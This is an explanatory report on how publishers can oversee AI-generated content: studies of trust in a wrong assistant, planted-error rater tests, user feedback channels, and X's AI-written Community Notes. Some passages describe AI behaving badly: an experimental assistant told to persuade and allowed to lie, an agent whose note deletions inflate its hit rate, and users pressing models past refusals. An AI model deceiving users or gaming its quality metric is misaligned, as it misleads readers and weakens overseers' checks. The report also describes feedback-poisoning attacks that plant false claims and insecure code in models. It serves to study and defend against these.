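People can learn to distrust a bad assistant, but only if they find out when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the third, students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued with every student against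 a correct answer they felt very sure about.

Among students who learned the correct answer after each argument, the assistant won the fifth argument 67% of the time if it had been right in the first four and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who received no feedback, it won 38% of the time after being right and 48% after being wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

The earlier experiments suggest that people start with high trust in an assistant and lose it when they see errors. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded students 42% of the time in conversation, but only 17% of the time when it gave a one-line hint with no argument. The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so an ordinary rating assistant may do less damage. But raters who check news summaries seldom learn which of their judgments were wrong, so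 they are in the same position as the students who got no feedback.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To give raters feedback, a publisher needs some outputs whose faults it already knows. Dong and colleagues planted errors in the output of EduPanel, an AI system that scores teaching videos, by changing some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Their 12 experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

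The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught too much praise more often than too much criticism (51% against 40%).

The experts often kept their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. This isn't necessarily a failure, since an expert who has already given the right score should keep it when the AI's is wrong. A publisher therefore can't detect AI errors by watching whether raters change their scores, and should ask them directly whether they agree with the AI's score.

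The 44% is probably too high for errors in general. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of their 34 planted errors, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Real errors include both kinds. The figure also comes from experts checking an AI's scores, so a publisher would have to measure its own raters on its own summaries.

### Estimating the true fault rate from flags

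Suppose that 10% of the news agent's 10,000 daily summaries are faulty, and that its raters also catch 44% of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| All | 1,340 | 8,660 | 10,000 |

Raters flag 1,340 of the summaries (13.4%), but only 440 of those flags, about a third, are right. Most are wrong because the false-alarm rate, though much lower than the catch rate, applies to nine times as many summaries. An editor who reads every flagged summary will still miss the 560 faulty ones that raters didn't flag.

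Having three raters check each summary and acting on any flag would raise the catch rate to 82% if their misses were independent, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate to 27%. Raters often miss the same errors, as all 12 experts did with the biology video, so the catch rate could rise much less.

The share of summaries that raters flag depends on the true fault rate like this:

share flagged = fault rate × catch rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate.

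Here, that is 0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.134. The publisher sees only the 0.134, but can solve the equation for the fault rate:

fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)
= (0.134 − 0.10) ÷ (0.44 − 0.10) = 0.10.

Without this correction, the publisher could badly misread a change in the share of summaries that raters flag. If the true fault rate doubled from 10% to 20%, that share would rise only from 13.4% to 16.8%. If every summary were sound, raters would still flag 10% of them.

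The publisher can measure the two rates in the formula by planting test items. Editors carefully check a set of summaries, then the publisher inserts known errors into some of the sound ones and mixes both kinds, unmarked, into the raters' normal work. The catch rate is the share of altered summaries that raters flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered sound summaries that they flag. After each test item, the publisher can tell the rater the right answer, giving the feedback that Jones and colleagues found so important. The publisher must keep the altered summaries off the site and stop using any that raters recognize.

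The formula is sensitive to small mistakes in the false-alarm rate. With the same number of flags, the estimated share of faulty summaries would be 15% if the false-alarm rate were 8% instead of 10%, and about 4% if it were 12%. Even with 100 altered summaries and 900 sound ones, an estimate that 10% of summaries are faulty would have a margin of error of about six points either way. To find 900 sound summaries, editors would have to check about 1,000, and they could use the faults they found to estimate that day's fault rate to within about two points. But the publisher can reuse test items to track changes. A mistake in the false-alarm rate shifts every week's estimate in the same direction, so it largely cancels out when the publisher compares weeks.

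Planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. If 10% of the summaries are faulty, and raters catch 55% of the planted errors but only 29% of the real ones, they will flag 11.9% of the summaries, and the formula will give a fault rate of only 4%.

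## Collecting feedback from users after release

Once a system is public, its users see far more outputs than paid raters could check, and some users will object when something is wrong. A publisher can measure what share of errors its raters catch by planting errors in the outputs they check, but it can't plant errors in what the public reads. It therefore can't measure in this way what share its users catch, and has only the feedback they choose to send.

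### One mistake, five channels

Suppose the news agent writes that a court convicted a restaurant owner of breaking hygiene rules, when in fact the court acquitted her. The site also has a chat window where readers can ask the agent about a story. The publisher could learn of the mistake in five ways:

| Channel | What the publisher receives | What the team can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | One vote against the summary | Compare the number of votes with other summaries |
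| Flag with a reason | "Inaccurate" | Send the summary to an editor for checking |
| Free text | "She was cleared" | Go straight to the wrong sentence |
| Correction in the chat window | "No, the court acquitted her" | Fix the published summary, if anyone looks at the chats |
| Complaint from the owner | The court's ruling and a request for a correction | Fix the summary and search for others that repeat the claim |

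Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are mainly useful for comparing two versions of the agent over thousands of summaries. If users also select a reason for their rating, software can send accuracy problems to an editor and copyright problems to a lawyer. Free-text comments have to be read by a person, and reading 5,000 of them at half a minute each would take about 42 hours.

The owner knows the facts better than most readers and has the strongest motive to write. She also has an interest in the outcome, as would an owner whom the court had convicted, so an editor must check the ruling before changing anything.

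### Faults in current feedback tools

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of these channels by academic researchers and eBay. The team inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback tool for those features. The other 32 included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and six of eBay's own features. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three of 12 products against 11 usability criteria.

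Many of the tools were hard to find. Some appeared only when a user hovered over the output or pressed and held it, and some products had them on their website but not in their app. Every form listed quality problems such as relevance and accuracy, but only some listed bias, offense or other harms. Some listed harms only in a submenu or behind a separate "Report" link. Others used jargon such as "overactive refusal", and the employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Most products didn't explain who would read the feedback or how the company would use it.

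The researchers then designed a clickable mock-up for four eBay features. Thumbs icons opened a form with eight preset reasons and an optional comment box. After submitting the form, users saw a thank-you message with a link to withdraw their feedback. Thirteen eBay users tried the mock-up. Each watched a clip of a feature, imagined a problem such as a biased or inaccurate response, and thought aloud while reporting it.

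Every participant in a study by Frik and colleagues noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when they were below the output. But some participants with a serious problem to report looked for a report link or customer support instead, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A product that offers only thumbs may therefore miss the most important reports. Frik and colleagues recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" option, for example in a menu, because a flag icon beside the thumbs confused some participants.

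The preset reasons also caused trouble. People who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and most took "unsafe" to mean physical danger. The researchers suggest merging three categories into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". This would make the form easier to fill in but the feedback less precise. A publisher could let readers choose from the broad categories and have paid raters answer the specific questions about each flagged summary.

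The study asked thirteen people to report imaginary problems, which can show where a form is confusing but not how many real users would fill it in. eBay funded the study and plans to use a version of the tool, though the academic researchers ran the user tests themselves. A live trial could give half the users the old form and half the new one. It should compare how many confirmed faults each group reports, since a more inviting form could also attract more unfounded complaints.

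### Corrections typed in conversation

Users can tell a chatbot that it is wrong without filling in a feedback form. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't read the conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had an AI model label them and gave the researchers totals for groups of similar conversations.

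Nearly half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, which the study defined as anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42.0% of these, an underspecified request and the model's misreading of it compounded each other. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6%, and the user alone in 19.4%. Invented content accounted for 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations. It could be much more common than that, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to slow down.

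Users took active steps to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The most common was a direct repair, such as correcting the model or pasting in a missing text, and the next was restating the request. The results varied:

| What the user did | Friction was productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
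| Asked a clarifying question or otherwise probed for a misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| Made a direct repair of any kind | 61.8% |

Rewording the request was less reliable. It led to an unproductive outcome 19.8% of the time, and 40.4% of the time when users did it after removing an image.

"Productive" meant that the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning, as judged by an AI model rather than the users. The researchers had tested the labeling instructions on ten conversations for each kind of label. The AI's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until every label matched. Because the instructions were fitted to the test conversations, this is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on others. The comparison between strategies also wasn't an experiment, so differences between users may explain some of the results. For example, someone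 who can correct a factual error already knows the answer, which makes a good outcome more likely whatever they type.

For the news agent's publisher, the bigger problem is that correcting the agent in a chat fixes only that chat. A reader may tell the agent that the restaurant owner was innocent and get an apology, while the false summary stays on the site. The publisher needs software that picks out claims of factual error from the chats and sends them to an editor with the article.

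The editor's check matters because users aren't always right, and some aren't trying to correct anything. The active responses that Shao and colleagues counted included attempts to push the model past a refusal by claiming urgency or authority. A model trained to treat every objection as a correction would learn to give in to such pressure.

### From 10,000 harmful outputs to 40 reports

Feedback comes only from people who notice a problem and bother to report it. Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 10,000 are harmful. Users notice the harm in 2,000 of these (20%) and report 40 of those (2%). Users also give a thumbs-down to 4,950 of the 990,000 harmless outputs (0.5%) because they are dull, long or unhelpful. Reports of harm then make up 40 of the 4,990 pieces of negative feedback, or 0.8%.

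In this example, 1% of all outputs are harmful, and users object to 0.4% of the harmful outputs and 0.5% of the harmless ones. A reviewer would therefore find harmful outputs slightly more often by picking outputs at random than by reading the ones users objected to.

Total negative feedback is no better as a warning. If the number of harmful outputs doubled to 20,000, reports of harm would rise to 80, but thumbs-down on harmless outputs would fall to 4,900, so the total would drop from 4,990 to 4,980. And if a redesigned button doubled the share of noticed harms that users report, reports of harm would double even though the system was no more harmful.

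The publisher can do better by sorting the feedback and adding other sources. Suppose 30 of the 40 people reporting harm choose a reason such as "harmful", and 1% of the other 4,950 also choose it, by mistake or out of annoyance. Suppose also that reviewers check 2,000 randomly chosen outputs, and that people outside the user base send 60 complaints, half of them justified.

| What reviewers read | Number | Harmful outputs found | Share harmful |
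|---|---|---|---|
| All negative feedback | 4,990 | 40 | 0.8% |
| Feedback marked "harmful" | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| Random outputs | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Outside complaints | 60 | 30 | 50% |

Sorting by reason saves the most work, because reviewers find three quarters of the reported harms by reading 80 items instead of 4,990. But it can't uncover any of the 9,960 harmful outputs that nobody reported.

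The random audit finds few harmful outputs for the effort, but it is the only one of these methods that shows how many there are. Finding 20 harmful outputs in a sample of 2,000 lets the publisher estimate that about 5,600 to 14,400 of the million are harmful. If the reviewers make mistakes, the publisher has to correct this estimate for their catch rate and false-alarm rate.

The people an output harms are often not its users, and they can report harms that users are badly placed to see. The restaurant owner may never visit the news site, and the immigrant whom the housing summary singled out may not read the language it was written in. If a chatbot tells an employer something false about a job applicant, the applicant won't know the conversation took place. A feedback button under the output doesn't help any of them. The publisher should have a complaints page that anyone can find and use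 without an account, and it should accept a link, a screenshot or a copied passage as evidence.

A single complaint can also help editors find many other faults. If the agent confused the restaurant owner with someone of the same name, an editor can search the archive for that name and correct every summary with the same mistake. Journalists, doctors and advocacy groups can be especially useful because they may see the same fault in many places, while each user sees it only once.

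### Feedback in bad faith

Some people send false feedback on purpose. If the publisher uses feedback only to choose which summaries an editor should read, this wastes the editor's time. The damage can be greater if a developer trains the model on the feedback, because one person's votes may then change what everyone else sees.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers can teach small open models false claims. They simulated such a user and trained the models on that user's feedback mixed with ordinary feedback. In one test, with 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model chose a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%.

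Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the effect of malicious feedback. With 100 malicious examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, a model chose false financial headlines 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no malicious examples. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a large user base isn't much protection by itself.

The effect was weaker when the models answered in their own words. With moderate amounts of malicious feedback, they went back to their original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test in which half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Programming was more vulnerable. A model trained on only 200 malicious examples used an insecure pattern in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues did not test commercial systems, which may have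 defenses that the small models lacked.

The first defense is to limit one person's influence. If each account can contribute only two ratings to a round of training, someone who needs 100 malicious ratings must control 50 accounts. That is difficult only if accounts are hard to get, so the publisher could count ratings only from subscribers or from accounts more than a month old. The limit should not apply to reports that an editor reads, because a reader who has found 20 real errors should be able to report them all.

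Limiting how much feedback each person can give won't stop a group from coordinating to skew the results. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), a Reddit moderator suggested letting communities correct software that detects hate speech, but warned that some would mark everything they agreed with as not hateful. Organized rating is also a problem for X, which uses users' ratings to choose which notes to show on posts.

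Test items can help identify groups and individuals who vote in bad faith. On a live site, editors can create them by checking a random selection of published summaries and recording which are sound. A user who repeatedly flags the sound ones as false is probably careless or dishonest, and the publisher can give that user's votes less weight. Editors should read the user's reasons first, in case the user noticed something they missed.

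A delay before training gives the publisher time to find such accounts. A five-hour training cycle like Cursor's leaves little time for this. A news site that waits a week can compare the votes with its editors' corrections and discard the votes that turned out to be false.

A sudden rise in flags also needs a person's attention. If a summary that normally gets five flags a day gets 400 in an hour, the cause may be a coordinated campaign or a serious error in a popular story. Software that automatically discarded the flags would miss a real error, and software that automatically removed the summary would let any large group censor the site.

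Finally, the publisher should test the retrained model on the subjects that attracted unusual feedback. General tests may miss the damage. Hillel and colleagues' models learned false claims while their scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applied a method for mathematically certifying resistance to malicious data to a simple reward model trained on helpfulness ratings, but a developer would need to certify much larger models.

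### Channels flooded by AI-written reports

Reports can overwhelm the people who read them even when nobody intends harm. The clearest cases so far come from software and books, where AI has made it easy to write a detailed error report. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and his project paid up to $10,000 for reports of security flaws. He estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but that the share fell to one in 20 or 30 as the number of AI-written reports grew, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. Stenberg suspected that people were sending the AI-written reports for the money.

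The project ended its bounty program on February 1, 2026, and junk reports largely stopped, but the workload grew. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that almost all of them involved AI, and that 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. His team then had to read about six or seven reports to find a real flaw, instead of 20 or 30, and had many more real flaws to fix. Ending the payments may explain only part of the drop in junk reports, because AI tools were also improving.

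The project then refused all vulnerability reports for July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. When it reopened in August, the backlog he had feared didn't appear. According to *Daniel's week*, August 8 (Stenberg, 2026), seven reports arrived that week, and one described a new vulnerability.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than 50 years. In a notice titled *Moratorium*, he announced that he would not look at reports submitted after November 25, 2026, until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. AI had helped readers send reports faster than he could check them, and a random sample showed that the vast majority of recent reports were about errors that others had already found.

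A news publisher can expect the same pressure, but it can't close its complaints page for a month while a false accusation stays online. It can group reports about the same sentence so that an editor checks the claim once, and it can show readers which errors it has corrected. It can also require each report to quote the disputed sentence and cite evidence. Rejecting every report that AI helped to write would be a mistake, since curl's experience suggests that many will be right. Some people may also need that help to explain what is wrong.

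### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyze data about those systems throughout their lifetime. Frik and colleagues note that user feedback is one way to do this. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028. A news summarizer would probably not count as high-risk.

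The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host other people's content to let anyone, including people who don't use the service, report illegal content electronically, and to tell the sender what they decided. This rule would apply to a forum where users post AI-written articles, but generally not to what a publisher writes on its own site.

The restaurant owner may have a stronger claim under EU data-protection law, which gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. An organization normally has a month to respond. National exemptions for journalism may limit this right against a news site, but usually not against a chatbot company.

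In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published research on monitoring AI after release but has not required it. For the agency, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They found that people across the field agree that released AI should be monitored but lack established methods for doing so. The paper lists the burden on users as an open question.

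## Screening AI-written Community Notes by human rating

On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections, called Community Notes, to posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other approve it. Most sites instead collect ratings after they publish. The program began in January 2021, and AI agents have also written notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the program at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that X was showing 86% more notes a day a year after the agents joined.

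X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check how well the screening works. Few other systems that screen AI-written text allow this.

### One note, from request to display

Suppose someone on X repeats the news agent's false summary, posting that auditors have uncovered fraud in a city's housing benefits. Readers who doubt the post can request a note or ask X's chatbot, "@grok is this true?" X sorts posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signaled that something is wrong, and AI agents choose posts from those feeds. In June 2026, the smallest feed, which requires several requests for a note, received 428 posts a day, while the largest, which requires only one indirect signal, received 24,389. Posts typically reached the largest feed about three hours after publication and the smallest after ten.

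X's own agent, the Community Writer, first predicts which posts are likely to end up displaying a note. Two versions of X's AI model, Grok, then research each of those posts and either decline to write or draft up to three notes. A draft about the audit might read: "Auditors found mistakes in 12 of 400 claims, but no fraud. Council staff made nine of the mistakes." According to X's developer documentation, a note can be at most 280 characters long and must link to a source.

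Other models then screen the draft. One predicts whether raters will find it helpful, and another checks for mistakes that raters have recently marked notes down for. If the post has a picture or video, a third checks whether screenshots of the cited pages show the same thing. Few drafts pass these checks. Over 28 days, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981, and X eventually showed its notes on 946.

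Raters see the submitted note labeled as AI-written. They mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can select reasons. In practice, X needs at least ten ratings to show a note and five to reject one. Until then the note is undecided, and only the program's contributors can see it. If the audit note is still undecided after an hour, the Community Writer may submit a revised version, and it may try again after three hours. If the early ratings are bad, the Community Writer deletes the note.

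### The bridging algorithm

To decide which notes to show, X uses a form of bridging. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the central formula:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The term μ is how much raters in general tend to approve of notes, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The term *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is the note's appeal to people with that viewpoint. The approval these terms don't explain is *i*ₙ, the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm looks for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, without being told anyone's politics, but on X they correspond closely to left and right.

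X's guide to the algorithm gives 0.40 as the main score threshold for showing a note. Suppose 80 raters on the left, each with a viewpoint of −1, and 20 on the right, each with +1, rate two notes. Suppose also that μ is 0.3 and that no rater is unusually strict or lenient.

| | Left: "helpful" | Right: "helpful" | All: "helpful" | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 83% | 0.275 | Not shown |
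| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.50 | Shown |

For Note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the left and 0.15 for the right:

0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1
0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.15.

Adding the two lines gives 0.6 + 2*i*ₙ = 1.15, so the score is 0.275. The note's slant, *f*ₙ, is −0.425, which accounts for the rest of the left's approval. Note B has a slant of zero because both sides approve of it equally, so its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A majority vote would have shown both notes and ranked Note A higher.

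In this simple case, the 20 raters on the right count as much as the 80 on the left. The real algorithm handles many shades of opinion and applies further rules. It also pulls every score towards zero, which affects notes with few ratings most (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). A good note with a dozen ratings can therefore score lower than an equally good one with a hundred.

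Bridging protects a group only if its members rate differently from other people across many notes. In the burglary example, eight of ten members of a religious minority objected to a summary that almost everyone else accepted. If those ten were spread across the political left and right, the algorithm would have no viewpoint term for them and would treat their objections as noise.

### How ratings control the agents

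Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can set up an agent if the account isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The agent must pass a test on its 50 most recent notes before raters see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automated check for harassment and abuse. A third check uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether people would find each note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. This third check is fairly easy to pass, and only five of the 65 accounts that began the test failed it. Of the rest, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 passed and published notes.

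After that, human ratings limit how much an agent can write. X calculates a hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) ÷ (helpful + not helpful + undecided).

Suppose that of an agent's last 100 notes, raters found 12 helpful and three not helpful, and left 85 undecided. Its hit rate is (12 − 3) ÷ 100, or 9%. X's published formula turns this into a daily quota:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
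|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 9% | 43 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The first row is roughly what an agent would get if it only matched the average human writer. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, raters find 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a difference of 1.4 points. The formula doesn't apply to human writers, so X holds a prolific agent to a much higher standard than a person. An agent also can't publish more than five times its recent daily average, and if eight of its last ten decided notes were unhelpful, its quota drops to two notes a day.

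X also calculates a hit rate for the past 14 days that leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that agents aren't penalized for writing about obscure posts. It uses whichever rate is higher. If the 100 notes all fall within the 14 days and 40 of the 85 undecided ones have fewer than ten ratings, the rate becomes 9 ÷ 60, or 15%, and the quota rises from 43 to 200.

Deleting notes can also raise an agent's hit rate, because a deleted note stays in the total but can no longer count as unhelpful. If the agent had deleted its three bad notes in time, its basic hit rate would have been 12% instead of 9%, and its quota 110 instead of 43. This is a reasonable reward, since early deletion saves raters' time. But it means that the hit rate depends on how quickly an agent withdraws bad notes as well as how well it writes.

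Agents with better records also get access to more posts. To use anything beyond the smallest feed, an agent needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5% and a rejection rate no higher than 10%. For the largest feed, its helpful notes over the past 90 days must outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100.

### What the Community Writer learns from ratings

The Community Writer uses ratings at almost every step. X trained one of the Community Writer's two writing models, and the model that predicts whether a draft will succeed, on what people had previously found helpful. Another model reads the Community Writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures before judging each new draft, so it can adapt to changes in raters' opinions without retraining.

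Once a note is submitted, the agent checks its ratings every 60 seconds. A statistical model counts the approvals, rejections and stated reasons from raters on the left, on the right and in the middle, and predicts whether the note will reach the threshold. The agent can delete a note after three ratings if the model predicts failure with very high confidence. Otherwise it waits for at least five.

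Three ratings can give the wrong impression of a note. If 70% of raters would eventually approve of it, the first three will all reject it about 3% of the time. The risk is small for one note, but the Community Writer submitted notes on tens of thousands of posts in June. X accepts some of these mistakes to save its volunteers' time. Its deletion model gets more accurate as ratings accumulate, but nobody finds out whether a deleted note would have earned better ratings later.

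### Three evaluations with different answers

Li and Bakker, researchers at MIT, ran their own AI agent for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, compared all the AI agents with all human writers and found nearly the reverse, with X showing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. X conducted the third evaluation itself.

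| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | University researchers testing their own agent | Think tank using X's public data | X's team, mainly testing X's own agent |
| Period | November 2025 to January 2026 | September 2025 to March 2026 | June 2–29, 2026 |
| AI notes | 1,614 | 31,464 | 41% of all proposed notes |
| Compared with | 1,332 human notes on the same posts | 392,451 human notes on any posts | All other notes |
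| Main result | X showed fewer AI notes | X showed AI notes twice as often | X's agent wrote 52% of shown notes and used 22% of ratings |

Much of the conflict between the first two studies probably comes from the choice of posts. Human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time on the posts that Li and Bakker's agent wrote about, but only 8.9% across X as a whole. People can write notes on any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see, and many use notes to warn about cryptocurrency scams. Agents can write only about posts that users have already questioned. R Street's comparison therefore favors the agents, because their posts are easier. If human writers had written about the same kinds of posts, much of the AI lead might have disappeared.

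Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem. Their agent could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. Later notes get less attention, and the typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note. This put the AI notes at a disadvantage because the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

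The researchers also looked at the 108,169 individual ratings, which don't depend on how many a note received. Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes:

| Raters | Marked AI notes helpful | Marked human notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI and human notes behind these averages may still differ in who rated them and which posts they were on. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. They preferred the AI note in about 16% of cases and the human note in about 13%.

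By June 2026, X's own agent was no longer submitting its notes late. When it and another writer both covered a post, it submitted the first surviving note 60% of the time, probably because it had the largest and fastest feed. X's figures also imply that the agent's notes were about 1.6 times as likely to appear as everyone else's, and that other writers' notes took nearly four times as many ratings for each one shown. R Street found a similar gap, with 304 ratings for each successful AI note and 908 for each successful human one. Some of X's advantage comes from deleting weak notes before they collect more ratings, and X says it didn't adjust for differences in cost or feeds between agents.

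None of the three studies hid the authorship of the notes, and the experiment with human and AI news summaries showed that labels can change what raters prefer. The label may therefore have raised or lowered approval of the AI notes. Both MIT researchers had also written the 2025 proposal for AI notes with members of X's team, so they were not complete outsiders.

When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, 50.6% said the post didn't need a note, compared with 42.4% for human notes. R Street gives the example of an agent that correctly explained where a meme character came from, without realizing the post was a joke. Such a note would pass a fact-check, and raters would catch the fault only if asked whether the note was relevant. However, raters were less likely to call AI notes biased or argumentative than human notes.

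### Notes without enough ratings

Most notes never get a decision. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that X shows 10% of notes, that this share is falling, and that turnover among note writers is high. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing. Li and colleagues had warned that AI agents might overload the raters, which is why the quota and the early deletions matter.

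R Street argues that more ratings would release many good notes, but its estimate of how many is probably too optimistic. It counted 7,040 AI notes that lacked only ratings and estimated that 6,193 would succeed if people rated them. Among AI notes that reached a decision, raters found 88.8% helpful, against 68.5% for human notes. But raters choose what to rate, and Miller and colleagues point out that they can skip notes they don't find helpful, so the notes with too few ratings may be worse than the others. Deleting failed notes would also raise an agent's success rate among those that remain.

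Delays make successful notes less useful. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and the appearance of a helpful note, although most people see a post in its first few hours. R Street found that notes typically waited about six hours for a decision, whether a person or an AI had written them. The two figures are compatible because ISD counted from the post's appearance and R Street from the note's submission. A faster AI agent can submit a note sooner, but it can't shorten the time raters take.

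The news agent's publisher would have the same problem if it copied X's system. Ten ratings for each of 10,000 summaries would mean 100,000 ratings a day. At a minute and a half each, which is R Street's assumption for notes, they would take 2,500 hours, compared with 333 hours for having one editor check each summary. The publisher could screen only a small number of disputed summaries this way, and even 100 a day would take 25 hours.

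### True notes on partisan subjects

A true note will fail if one side refuses to approve it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumor that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website while the vote totals were changing. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both people and AI agents submitted notes, but none passed.

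Political disagreement among raters may be a bigger obstacle for AI notes than the shortage of raters. X has a filter that leaves a note undecided if its early ratings split sharply along political lines, even when most raters approve of it. R Street's totals for undecided AI notes imply that the filter had blocked about 15,000, roughly twice as many as lacked ratings. Some of the blocked notes were probably slanted and deserved to fail, but the data can't show how many were true.

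*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) cites a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never reached users. AI agents have reduced this problem but not solved it. In R Street's data, X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, though, as before, the agents may have chosen easier posts. Li and Bakker also found that the advantage of AI notes shrank among raters with stronger political views, especially on the right.

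The quota could make matters worse. An agent that writes true but divisive notes will get more undecided results, which lower its hit rate and its quota, while one that sticks to fake animal videos will have a higher hit rate and be allowed to write more. X's rules therefore reward agents for avoiding politics, though X hasn't published evidence that agents avoid it for this reason.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, collected posts on X that made false claims about the 2026 midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% had no visible note and only 13 had one. If the percentage refers to posts, the sample was about 188. One post without a note claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, who controls X, made at least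 four of the false claims, and none of those had a note.

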